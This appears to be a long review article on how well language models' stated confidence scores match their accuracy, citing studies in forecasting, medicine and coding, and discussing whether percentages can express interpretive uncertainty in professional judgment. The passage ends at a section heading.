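The researchers designed one of the sets, LifeEval, so they could control its difficulty exactly. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at death. It then states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability for any guess. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, while guessing within one year is very unlikely to succeed for someone of unknown age.

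When the guess had to fall within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence would be overconfident on a test where 40% of its answers were right and underconfident on one where 95% were right.

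Models trained to reason at length before answering had an average expected calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, stated almost the same confidence however hard the question was. But LifeEval may overstate how well reasoning models are calibrated, because the difficulty of each question is clear from its wording and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

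The pattern also appeared on ordinary tests. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science questions and on reading passages from a school exam. They tended to be overconfident on the law-school logic puzzles, where they averaged 58.6% correct.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found extreme overconfidence in small models on a hard test. They tested five open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question. The models answered between 16% and 29% of questions correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. On four easier tasks, stated confidence was often as well calibrated as token confidence, or better. The MMLU-Pro figures are therefore weak evidence about large models doing routine work.

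An engineer may want a percentage before handing a job to a model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the study. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker to the stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. The researchers switched off reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

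In another experiment, the researchers allowed reasoning and had ten models work through 499 software repairs from a test called SWE-bench Verified. Each model gave a new estimate after every action it took. As the work progressed, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

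This seems to conflict with the advantage of reasoning on LifeEval, but the tasks differ. A model can use general knowledge about lifespans to work out how hard a LifeEval question is, while it has no comparable knowledge for judging whether a particular repair will work. Most professional questions probably lie between these extremes.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 attempts by EF-8B, a small forecasting model, at questions about news events. The model was overconfident mainly when its scores were high. Scores below 50% were nearly accurate, but answers marked 75% were right 44% of the time, and answers marked 93% were right 70% of the time. How well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones also varied with the source of the questions. AUROC was 0.758 overall but 0.587 on questions from Al Jazeera.

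### What the number tracks

A written percentage may partly reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer, not just the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

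Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted correctness, which would be unexpected if it measured only correctness. The AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice on average, across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format. Token confidence showed no reliable difference between the two.

Such a gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off. Confidence would then predict almost perfectly whether the model answers, however poorly it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore took the ratings of four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part that token confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This argument relies on token confidence as a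 stand-in for the evidence behind an answer, which works less well for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

The model's internal activity supported the same conclusion. In Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, a simple classifier used the activity just after the answer to predict the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

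Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a high percentage is still some evidence that an answer is right. But when the pharmacist reads "90% confident", she may learn more about whether the chatbot would withdraw its cefepime dose if given the chance than about whether the dose is right.

Barkan and colleagues found results consistent with this account when they offered models a series of nine simulated coding contracts. Each contract earned the model $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed, and the contracts were chosen so that the model could complete about half. The models' decisions were broadly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke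 even. In both studies, stated confidence predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the model would succeed.

The numeric format itself may also encourage overconfidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 300 short stories that leave a question open. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The table shows how often the model wrongly expressed certainty, and how many of these errors disappeared when the researchers strengthened 20 internal features associated with uncertainty.

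| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| In words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| By answering "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| With a rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The researchers counted any rating below 5 as uncertain, even a 4. This result comes from one small model with its reasoning switched off, and it uses a five-point scale rather than percentages. But Kumaran also found scores crowded at the top of a scale from 0 to 100. Gemma 4 31B gave 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, although fewer than half of them were right.

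One possible alternative is token confidence, which often differs from the confidence the model states in writing. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135.

Studies differ on whether verbalized or token confidence is better, partly because they measure them differently. Kim and Kang compared the ECE of the two scores for five models on four tests. When they computed token confidence after a bare question, the two ECE values differed by 0.304 on average. They then used the prompt that had originally produced the answer, keeping the answers, written percentages and marks the same. This shifted the difference by 0.287 on average and reversed which score was better in eight of the 20 comparisons. The difference in AUROC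 shifted by 0.189, more than its original size of 0.145. A claim that one score is better therefore means little without the exact prompt.

### Medical questions

The best-known figures for medicine come from older models. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models of the GPT-4o generation on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rewordings of each, 1,965 in total. The table shows four of the models.

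| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

A doctor could have learned very little from these percentages. The paper's summary reports that GPT-4o had the largest gap between confidence in right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, but the detailed results show a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B stated higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Weaker models also tended to state higher confidence, so a doctor who chose the chatbot with the highest percentages might have picked a worse one.

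This is an early result, and newer models may be better at separating right from wrong clinical answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was better at this with trivia, but trivia questions are easier and have short, settled answers, so that result does not show that newer models would also improve on clinical questions.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) also tested older models: GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a version of Grok from July 2025. The models answered 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. About 98% of answers about terminology were accurate, but only 82% of answers about how certain a diagnosis was.

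The study identified 131 answers containing clinically significant misinformation. The share of these answers given a confidence of at least 8 was 93.8% for GPT-4o mini, 100% for Grok and 61.5% for Claude. A clinic that checked only answers below 8 would have missed most of them. These shares don't measure how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because that also depends on how often correct answers received an 8 or more. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, initially graded the answers, and its grades matched those of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

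### Why training can produce overconfidence

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for a wrong prediction is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the model does best when its probabilities match how often each token appears. In the second, developers train it to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. Ratings for helpfulness or style don't require accurate probabilities.

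*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the ECE of token confidence by 13.1 points. The chat format, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the model, added another 2.7 points to the ECE. Gemma 3 27B's ECE, for example, rose from 0.103 to 0.245. Zhang and colleagues also found a higher ECE for written scores, averaging 0.287 in models with instruction training and 0.191 in models without it.

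Training on human preferences could raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate in several ways. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident replies, training on their ratings will reward confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that the automatic graders used in this training favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. They also describe "preference collapse", in which training for the preferred reply lowers the probability of other answers that might be right. Concentrating probability on one answer raises token confidence even if the model has learned nothing new about the question.

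Training of this kind does not always make models overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o both went through it, and both were underconfident in some of the tests above.

Models also report higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and a proposed answer, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The average percentage was 18 points higher when the same answer was presented as the model's own. When the models chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model tested, the difference in percentages was 11 points.

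This effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. The researchers suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Chatbots are also known to agree with whatever the user proposes, but that tendency would have had the opposite effect.

### What repairs achieve

The simplest way to correct the scores is to recalibrate them on a set of checked answers. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for two standard recalibration methods on Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the first method cut ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 and the second only to 0.363, while AUROC stayed at 0.794 with both. On trivia questions, the first method left ECE almost unchanged, from 0.046 to 0.045, while the second cut it to 0.013.

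A correction fitted in one field can make scores worse in another. On the clinical questions from Omar and colleagues, GPT-4o's average confidence was 63% and its accuracy 74%, so a correction would raise its scores. But GPT-4o was overconfident on LifeEval, where its average confidence was 60% and its expected accuracy 54.5%, and on the software repairs. Raising its scores in either case would increase the error. The studies worded their requests differently, which may explain part of the difference. A hospital or engineering firm would face the same problem if its prompt differed from the developer's. Zhang and colleagues advise checking written confidence on held-out examples before using it to control decisions.

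People with access to a model's internal activity can use it, instead of the model's written score, to estimate the chance that an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes a small classifier that does this for the forecasting model EF-8B. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the written scores. The two had almost the same AUROC, so the classifier's estimates were better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary recalibration of the written scores might have achieved much of the same gain.

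Training can change how confidence scores rank answers, as well as how high the scores are. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each model attempted every training question ten times, and the share it got right became the target for its confidence. The training penalised the squared difference between the model's confidence and this target, as the Brier score does. It also pulled scores slightly towards 50% to stop them from collapsing to the extremes.

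The researchers also repeated each question with a black image in place of the scan, and with different wrong options. The training encouraged the model to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell when the scan was removed. The table shows the results for MedGemma 4B, an open medical model from Google, trained on questions from OmniMedVQA.

| Test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
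|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same source as the training questions) | 70.5%, 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA (new) | 45.5%, 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (new and hardest) | 23.8%, 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

The trained model became far better at separating right answers from wrong ones on OmniMedVQA, although its ECE there rose slightly. On PMC-VQA its ECE fell sharply, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved much less than on OmniMedVQA. On MedXpertQA the scores fell to a more realistic level but still gave almost no indication of which answers were right. A clinician using the model on such cases could tell from the scores that its answers as a whole were unreliable, but not which ones to check.

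ConfTuner, an earlier training method based on the Brier score, carried over less well when Senoglu and colleagues also tested it on MedGemma. The model's ECE was 0.074 on OmniMedVQA, but 0.299 on PMC-VQA and 0.561 on MedXpertQA. A developer who reported only the first figure would mislead readers about how the model performs on unfamiliar cases. Some researchers instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each answer according to a proper scoring rule.

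The easiest fix, which needs no training or checked answers, is to paste the question and the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct, without saying where it came from. For percentages, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE on average for every type of question: by 0.179 on MMLU, 0.148 on MMLU questions without answer options, 0.080 on school mathematics problems and 0.063 on TruthfulQA. The reduction also varied between models. On the mathematics problems, it was 0.241 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.003 for Qwen3 30B.

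The MMLU figure probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary user. The researchers asked each model to rate all four options, and three of the four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved calibration. A user normally asks only about the answer the model chose, which is right more often. If the model is already underconfident on that kind of question, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on *ConfidenceBench*, lowering its percentages would make them less accurate.

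## Kinds of uncertainty that one number merges

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score of 70% doesn't show why the answer might be wrong. The model may lack a fact, the outcome may depend on chance, the question may be unclear, or informed people may have good reasons to answer it differently. A professional would respond differently in each case.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra training or context would let a model do better than 50% when predicting heads.

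Interpretive uncertainty arises when a situation has several legitimate readings, and it can remain even when people agree on all the facts. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) calls it hermeneutic uncertainty, after the theory of interpretation. An unclear question also has several readings, but the person who asked it usually knows which one they meant.

In these invented examples, a chatbot answers each question with 70% confidence.

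| Kind | Question | Reason for the doubt | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A pharmacist asks which cefepime dose her hospital's drug reference gives | The reference has the answer, but the model may not have learned it | Look it up |
| Aleatoric | A doctor asks whether a course of tablets will cure a patient | The tablets cure 70% of such patients, and no known test predicts which ones | Accept the risk or choose another treatment |
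| Unclear question | A solicitor asks how long a client has to appeal | She did not name the court, and time limits differ | Ask which court she meant |
| Interpretive | A teacher asks whether a student's reading of a novel's religious themes is too narrow | Informed teachers disagree about what a good reading requires | Deliberate with colleagues |

The wrong response can waste time or do harm. If the doctor looks up the cure rate, she will find 70% again. If the solicitor looks up a time limit without noticing the ambiguity, she may find the limit for the wrong court.

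### One total, three causes

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, derive a formula that separates three of these causes. One version of it splits entropy, the measure of spread, into three parts:

total entropy = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic

The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the average drop in entropy from learning which of the model's competing accounts of the facts is right. The specification part is the further drop from also learning what the user meant. The aleatoric part is the entropy that remains.

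Suppose each of the first three questions in the table has two possible answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The solicitor's client, for example, has 21 days if she means one court and 42 if she means another. The total entropy is −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits for all three questions.

| Question | Residual aleatoric | Specification | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
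| Pharmacist's | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Doctor's | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Solicitor's | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

The parts distinguish these cases, but the 70% and the total do not. Vashurin and colleagues link each part to an action. Asking the user for clarification reduces the specification part, and using a better model reduces the epistemic part. Neither action reduces the residual part, which a system can avoid only by declining to answer. The pharmacist cannot improve the model, but she can reduce the epistemic part by checking her drug reference.

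These parts can't be observed directly, so the researchers approximate them by comparing answers across possible clarifications of a question and across versions of a model. They tested this on 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. Total entropy identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance. The specification part alone reached 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models used, and 0.77 to 0.79 on a set in which half the questions had been deliberately damaged. Even so, a system that relied on the specification part would often fail to ask the solicitor which court she meant, or would ask when she had already made it clear.

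The formula measures how far a prediction is likely to miss an outcome. It has no term for the uncertainty in the teacher's question, where the teachers disagree about what would count as a right answer.

### How ordinary scores respond

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 ways of scoring confidence or uncertainty on 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", had several acceptable answers. The third left out information needed to answer it, and the researchers marked any response wrong unless it asked for clarification.

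GPT-4.1's written confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on the single-answer questions, with an AUROC of 0.921. The AUROC fell to 0.625 on the questions with several correct answers, and to 0.662 when the researchers mixed unclear questions with the single-answer ones.

Scores based on agreement among a model's samples can be too low when a question has several acceptable answers. If experts would accept any of three cefepime regimens and a model recommends each a third of the time, every regimen scores only 33%. Scores can be too high when a question is unclear, because a model often settles on one reading and repeats it. GPT-4.1 answered all 539 unclear questions without once asking for clarification, though it had not been told to ask and a suitable prompt could change that.

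The paper also reports the same weakness in a smaller test of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The test measured how well rejecting low-scoring answers works, on a scale from 0 (no better than rejecting answers at random) to 1 (perfect). GPT-5.6's written confidence scored 0.48 on single-answer questions, 0.21 on questions with several correct answers and 0.39 when the set included unclear ones. GPT-5.4's scored 0.63, 0.48 and 0.58. All the questions were short, factual and in English, so the size of the drop may differ in professional work.

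Ambiguous questions are common. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a large collection of Google queries were ambiguous. Even "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers for different countries.

In medicine, a missing detail can affect safety, as when a user asks about taking ibuprofen for pain without mentioning age or symptoms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, which lowered the accuracy of the models they tested. They then trained a small classifier to spot vague questions from a model's internal activity, so that the system could ask for clarification before answering. Accuracy was 9.48% higher on average than with the baseline methods. The original exam questions contained the missing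 details, but a real user may not know them, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out.

Liu and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric and irreducible, although their system reduces it by asking questions. Kirchhof and colleagues find similar conflicts across the field. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two, one making the answer certainly yes and the other certainly no. Some researchers would say its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two possibilities contradict each other, while others would say it is close to zero because only two remain.

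The labels also depend on what someone can still do. A chatbot's uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far, but becomes reducible if it can ask another question. The uncertainty in the doctor's 70% would become epistemic if someone developed a test that predicted which patients the tablets would cure. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on earlier engineering research, which concluded that people use the labels mainly to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. It may therefore be more useful for a professional to ask what could still change the answer than which label applies.

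Showing separate percentages for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty might not help much. In one study, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the percentages would usually rise and fall together.

A written explanation of why a model is uncertain may be more useful than a single number. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model read several of the first model's answers to a question and judge whether the question was unclear or the first model lacked knowledge. When the researchers clarified the questions that the second model had labelled ambiguous, the first model's uncertainty fell sharply.

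### The argument that some uncertainty resists percentages

Delacroix and colleagues argue that percentages are the wrong way to express interpretive uncertainty. Their paper reports no experiment. They accept that percentages suit some clinical questions, such as whether an infection is bacterial.

In one of their cases, a patient often visits a physician with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system could give probabilities for various illnesses, but the physician must also decide how to interpret the symptoms if trauma affects them, what to document, and whether to ask the patient directly when disclosure could be dangerous.

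In another case, an AI system reviews a student's literary essay and detects cultural limitations in its interpretation of religious themes. The teacher can score the grammar but will find it harder to determine whether the interpretation reflects cultural bias or a gap in the analysis. The paper also mentions a mathematician who must distinguish procedural fluency from conceptual understanding.

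The paper does not set out its argument in formal steps, but a reconstruction needs three premises:

1. Some professional questions stay open because several readings are legitimate.
2. A percentage needs an event that can turn out true or false.
3. These open questions have no such event.

If all three are true, a percentage misdescribes these questions by implying that they have a correct answer, which the model has probably found. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), which builds on Delacroix's work, adds that when an AI system answers without hedging, the user may not realise that interpretation is still needed.

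In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer covering thousands of houses against fire faces risk, while the founder of a new kind of business faces uncertainty. In both cases, the unknown is whether an event will happen, such as a house fire or the failure of the business. Delacroix and colleagues add a third category, in which the issue is whether a probability is a suitable way to frame the judgment at all.

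### Do the questions really stay open?

More facts might not settle some disagreements about the essay. Two teachers may know the novel, the student and the religious tradition equally well, but one may want an interpretation to respect the tradition the novel draws on, while the other cares more about an original response.

But many disagreements that look interpretive are partly factual. If the student has confused two religious festivals, the teacher can look them up. A useful test is whether people would still disagree if they all knew the same facts. The paper doesn't measure how many professional questions people would still disagree on. An institution can also settle some questions with a rule, such as a marking scheme, although people may still dispute the rule.

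Delacroix and colleagues also object that AI systems rely on statistics about groups, while a physician treats one patient with a particular family, income and culture. This is a fair description of grouping loss, which one of the paper's co-authors, Gaël Varoquaux, has studied. A more specific percentage could reduce that loss, so although some percentages are too crude, it doesn't follow that the question has no answer.

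### Does a percentage need an event?

The strongest opposition comes from subjectivists, who regard a probability as a person's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the school, wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something" (quoted in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Probability Does Not Exist*). He applied this to forgotten past events, and even to digits of π that nobody has computed.

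Bets can measure such a belief. A doctor who is 70% sure that an infection is bacterial should regard £70 as a fair price for a bet that pays £100 if it is. Bets also show why beliefs should follow the rules of probability. If she is also 40% sure that the infection is not bacterial, she will pay £40 for the opposite bet. She will then have spent £110 to win £100, so she loses £10 whether or not the infection is bacterial. Leonard Savage, another leading subjectivist, extended the approach from bets to choices between actions in general.

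The statistician Dennis Lindley made the broadest claim. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and can do anything that alternative methods can do, but better. In *The philosophy of statistics* (2000), he concluded that uncertainties can combine only according to the rules of probability. On this view, the teacher could be 70% sure that the student's reading is too narrow, just as the doctor is 70% sure about the infection.

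De Finetti's theory supports this reply less than it seems to. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti assigned probabilities only to verifiable events, and that almost all other interpreters have overlooked this. A laboratory test could settle the doctor's bet, but nobody could settle the teacher's bet without first agreeing on what makes a reading too narrow, which is the point in dispute.

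A subjectivist could drop the requirement that the event be verifiable. A patient either is or is not being abused, even if nobody ever finds out, and a physician can reasonably be 30% sure that she is. A degree of belief therefore needs only a definite claim that is true or false.

A chatbot's confidence score also requires that somebody be able to mark the answers right or wrong, because its calibration and Brier score can't be measured otherwise. Without agreement on what counts as right, nobody can show that the score is too high, too low or accurate. The premise is therefore too strong for beliefs in general, but it holds for a score that professionals are supposed to rely on because of its track record.

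Delacroix and colleagues do not discuss de Finetti or Lindley. Their closest answer is that these uncertainties "cannot appropriately be reduced to a percentage", which leaves open whether someone could produce a coherent number. Flynn (2025), summarizing the paper in *Beyond Quantification*, writes that interpretive uncertainty "cannot meaningfully be reduced to a percentage". This claim is stronger, and the subjectivist reply is a more serious objection to it.

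### Can something else supply the event?

Several proposals would assign numbers even to open questions. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord treat moral theories as hypotheses that can have probabilities. Suppose a physician gives 60% to the view that a patient's consent should decide what goes in her record, and 40% to the view that her safety comes first. Suppose also that recording a suspicion without consent scores −10 on the consent view and +20 on the safety view, while leaving it out scores zero on both. The weighted total for recording it is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = +2, so by this method the physician should record it.

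Delacroix and colleagues grant that such methods offer individuals a principled way to decide, but object that they favour convergence over the dialogue through which professions work out their standards. This objection concerns the effects of using probabilities and does not show that moral views cannot have them. More fundamentally, the method assumes that a moral view can be correct or mistaken, whereas Delacroix and colleagues describe human values as "dynamic and unfinished". If values are unfinished, there may not yet be a correct view for the 60% to refer to. They assert this without arguing for it, and philosophers have not settled the question. Either way, a chatbot's 60% for a moral theory would have no track record.

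Another proposal is to replace the single percentage with a range. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes credal sets, which contain several plausible probability distributions and give each answer a lower and an upper probability. A range can distinguish a 70% based on plentiful evidence from a 70% that is little more than a guess. If the evidence supports anything from 40% to 85%, the doctor knows that more information might change her decision. But a range, like a single number, must refer to a definite event. "Between 40% and 85% likely to be too narrow" is no easier to check than "70% likely to be too narrow". Delacroix and colleagues similarly argue that technical advances, including Bayesian methods and better calibration, do not remove the mismatch between probabilities and professional judgment.

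A chatbot could also predict what a panel of experts would say. A school could test a claim such as "70% of experienced literature teachers would call this reading too narrow", and after enough panels the school could measure the chatbot's calibration. The figure would be useful to a teacher who had not realised that most of her colleagues disagreed with her.

A forecast of a panel's majority view would still answer a different question. The result depends on who sits on the panel, and the 30% who disagree may have a legitimate reading. The paper doesn't discuss this proposal, but it stresses that professional norms change. A forecast of today's majority view would not show whether the majority ought to reconsider.

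### Suspected abuse as two questions

The physician has to judge whether abuse is occurring and decide whether and how to document her suspicion. Once she has settled what counts as abuse, she can estimate the probability that it is occurring and revise it as she learns more. Research on similar patients could help her make that estimate. The decision about documentation depends on values as well as probabilities.

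Suppose two physicians agree that the chance of abuse is 30%. Let B be the benefit of a record if abuse is occurring and H the harm of a record if it isn't. Recording is worthwhile when 0.3 × B exceeds 0.7 × H, or more generally when the probability of abuse is above

H ÷ (B + H)

One physician thinks a record that might protect the patient is worth four times the harm of a mistaken one, so her threshold is 20% and she records the suspicion. Her colleague gives more weight to the patient's trust and considers the benefit and harm equal. His threshold is 50%, so he leaves it out. A more accurate estimate of the chance of abuse would not resolve their disagreement unless it fell below 20% or rose above 50%.

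The choice also depends on factual questions, such as whether a violent partner will see the record and whether a direct question will lead the patient to accept help or to stop coming. These outcomes have probabilities, even if nobody has good figures for them, so percentages can apply to more of the physician's case than the paper suggests. The physician must still decide how to weigh safety against trust and how much say the patient should have. Law or hospital policy may settle part of that decision, and a chatbot could be right or wrong about what the policy requires.

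If a chatbot tells the physician that it is "70% confident" she should document the suspicion, the number could be the probability that abuse occurred, that a policy requires documentation, or that her colleagues would agree. It could also reflect little more than how likely the model is to stick to its advice, as in Kumaran's experiments. Someone could in principle check any of the first three claims, but the physician cannot tell which one the number refers to.

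The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a confidence score has no track record behind it when people cannot agree on what would make the answer right. It doesn't show that percentages are unsuited to suspected abuse or literary interpretation as a whole, because both contain many factual questions. It also doesn't show that a person cannot hold a degree of belief about a moral claim. The paper also predicts that professionals' expertise will erode if AI systems express only quantifiable uncertainty, a claim that needs separate evidence.

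The physician can still ask the chatbot how often visit patterns like her patient's involve abuse, and compare its answer with published studies. But she has no similar way to check a percentage attached to "document it".

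## Conceptual and procedural understanding

Delacroix and colleagues think a percentage is also out of place when a mathematician judges whether a piece of work shows real understanding or only skill with a method. This case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a model's doubt about an answer concerns the choice of method or the calculation. The other is whether correct work, by a student or a model, shows understanding at all. A system can express doubt about the method and the calculation by giving a separate percentage for each, but understanding is harder to score.

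### What the terms mean

Procedural fluency is the ability to carry out a method correctly. Conceptual understanding is knowing why the method works, how the ideas behind it relate and when it applies. For example, a student can follow a procedure to add 1/2 and 1/3, finding a common denominator and getting 5/6. Even a student who doesn't remember that procedure might use a concept to see that 2/5 can't be the answer, because it is less than 1/2.

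The distinction comes from research on mathematics teaching. In 1986, James Hiebert and Patricia Lefevre described conceptual knowledge as richly connected. *Not a One-Way Street* (Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star, 2015) reports that researchers now mostly define it as knowledge of general principles, whether or not the learner has connected them to much else.

Tests of procedural knowledge use types of problem that students have practised, while tests of conceptual knowledge use relatively unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a procedure is correct, so that students have to reason from a principle instead of following a routine. Unfamiliar tasks are hard to find for a language model, because its training text may contain the same task or thousands like it.

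Researchers have had trouble measuring conceptual and procedural knowledge separately, because students who are good at one tend to be good at the other. D'Erchie, Forsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminant validity and interrelations of conceptual and procedural knowledge*, tested 571 German students aged about 15 on fractions and algebra. A statistical model with separate conceptual and procedural abilities for each topic fitted the results best, but the two were still highly correlated within each topic.

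Much of this overlap probably arises because learning one kind of knowledge helps people learn the other. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a short lesson on a procedure improved children's grasp of the concept, and a short lesson on the concept improved their use of the procedure. A teacher can therefore treat skill at one as fair evidence of the other, although many students calculate with fractions without understanding them well. Language models learn differently, so this inference may not hold for them.

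### Doubt about the method and doubt about the calculation

Suppose a doctor has measured the blood pressure of 30 patients before and after a new treatment, and asks a model whether it fell. The model has to choose a statistical test and compute it. Each patient appears twice, so the doctor needs a test for paired measurements rather than one for two separate groups. Counting the result as right only if the test is right too,

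P(result right) = P(right test) × P(right calculation | right test)

The table shows two invented cases. The last two columns assume that each check finds and corrects every error of its kind.

| Case | Right test | Right calculation | Result right | After rerunning the calculation | After a statistician reviews the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 59% | 60% | 99% |
| B | 99% | 60% | 59% | 99% | 60% |

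In case A, the doctor needs a statistician to look at the design of her study, but in case B she needs to run the calculation again, which statistical software can do in seconds. The true chances are equal and a confidence score of 59% is accurate in both cases, so neither better calibration nor lower grouping loss would help her distinguish them.

If she sees only the 59%, she will probably try the easier check first, which is a second run. In case A, this raises the chance of a correct result by less than one percentage point. The second run will also almost always reproduce the first number, which she may mistake for confirmation.

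With separate percentages for the test and the calculation, she would know which one to check. Each percentage would need its own record of checked answers, because marking only the final results doesn't show which part went wrong.

### Confidence for each step

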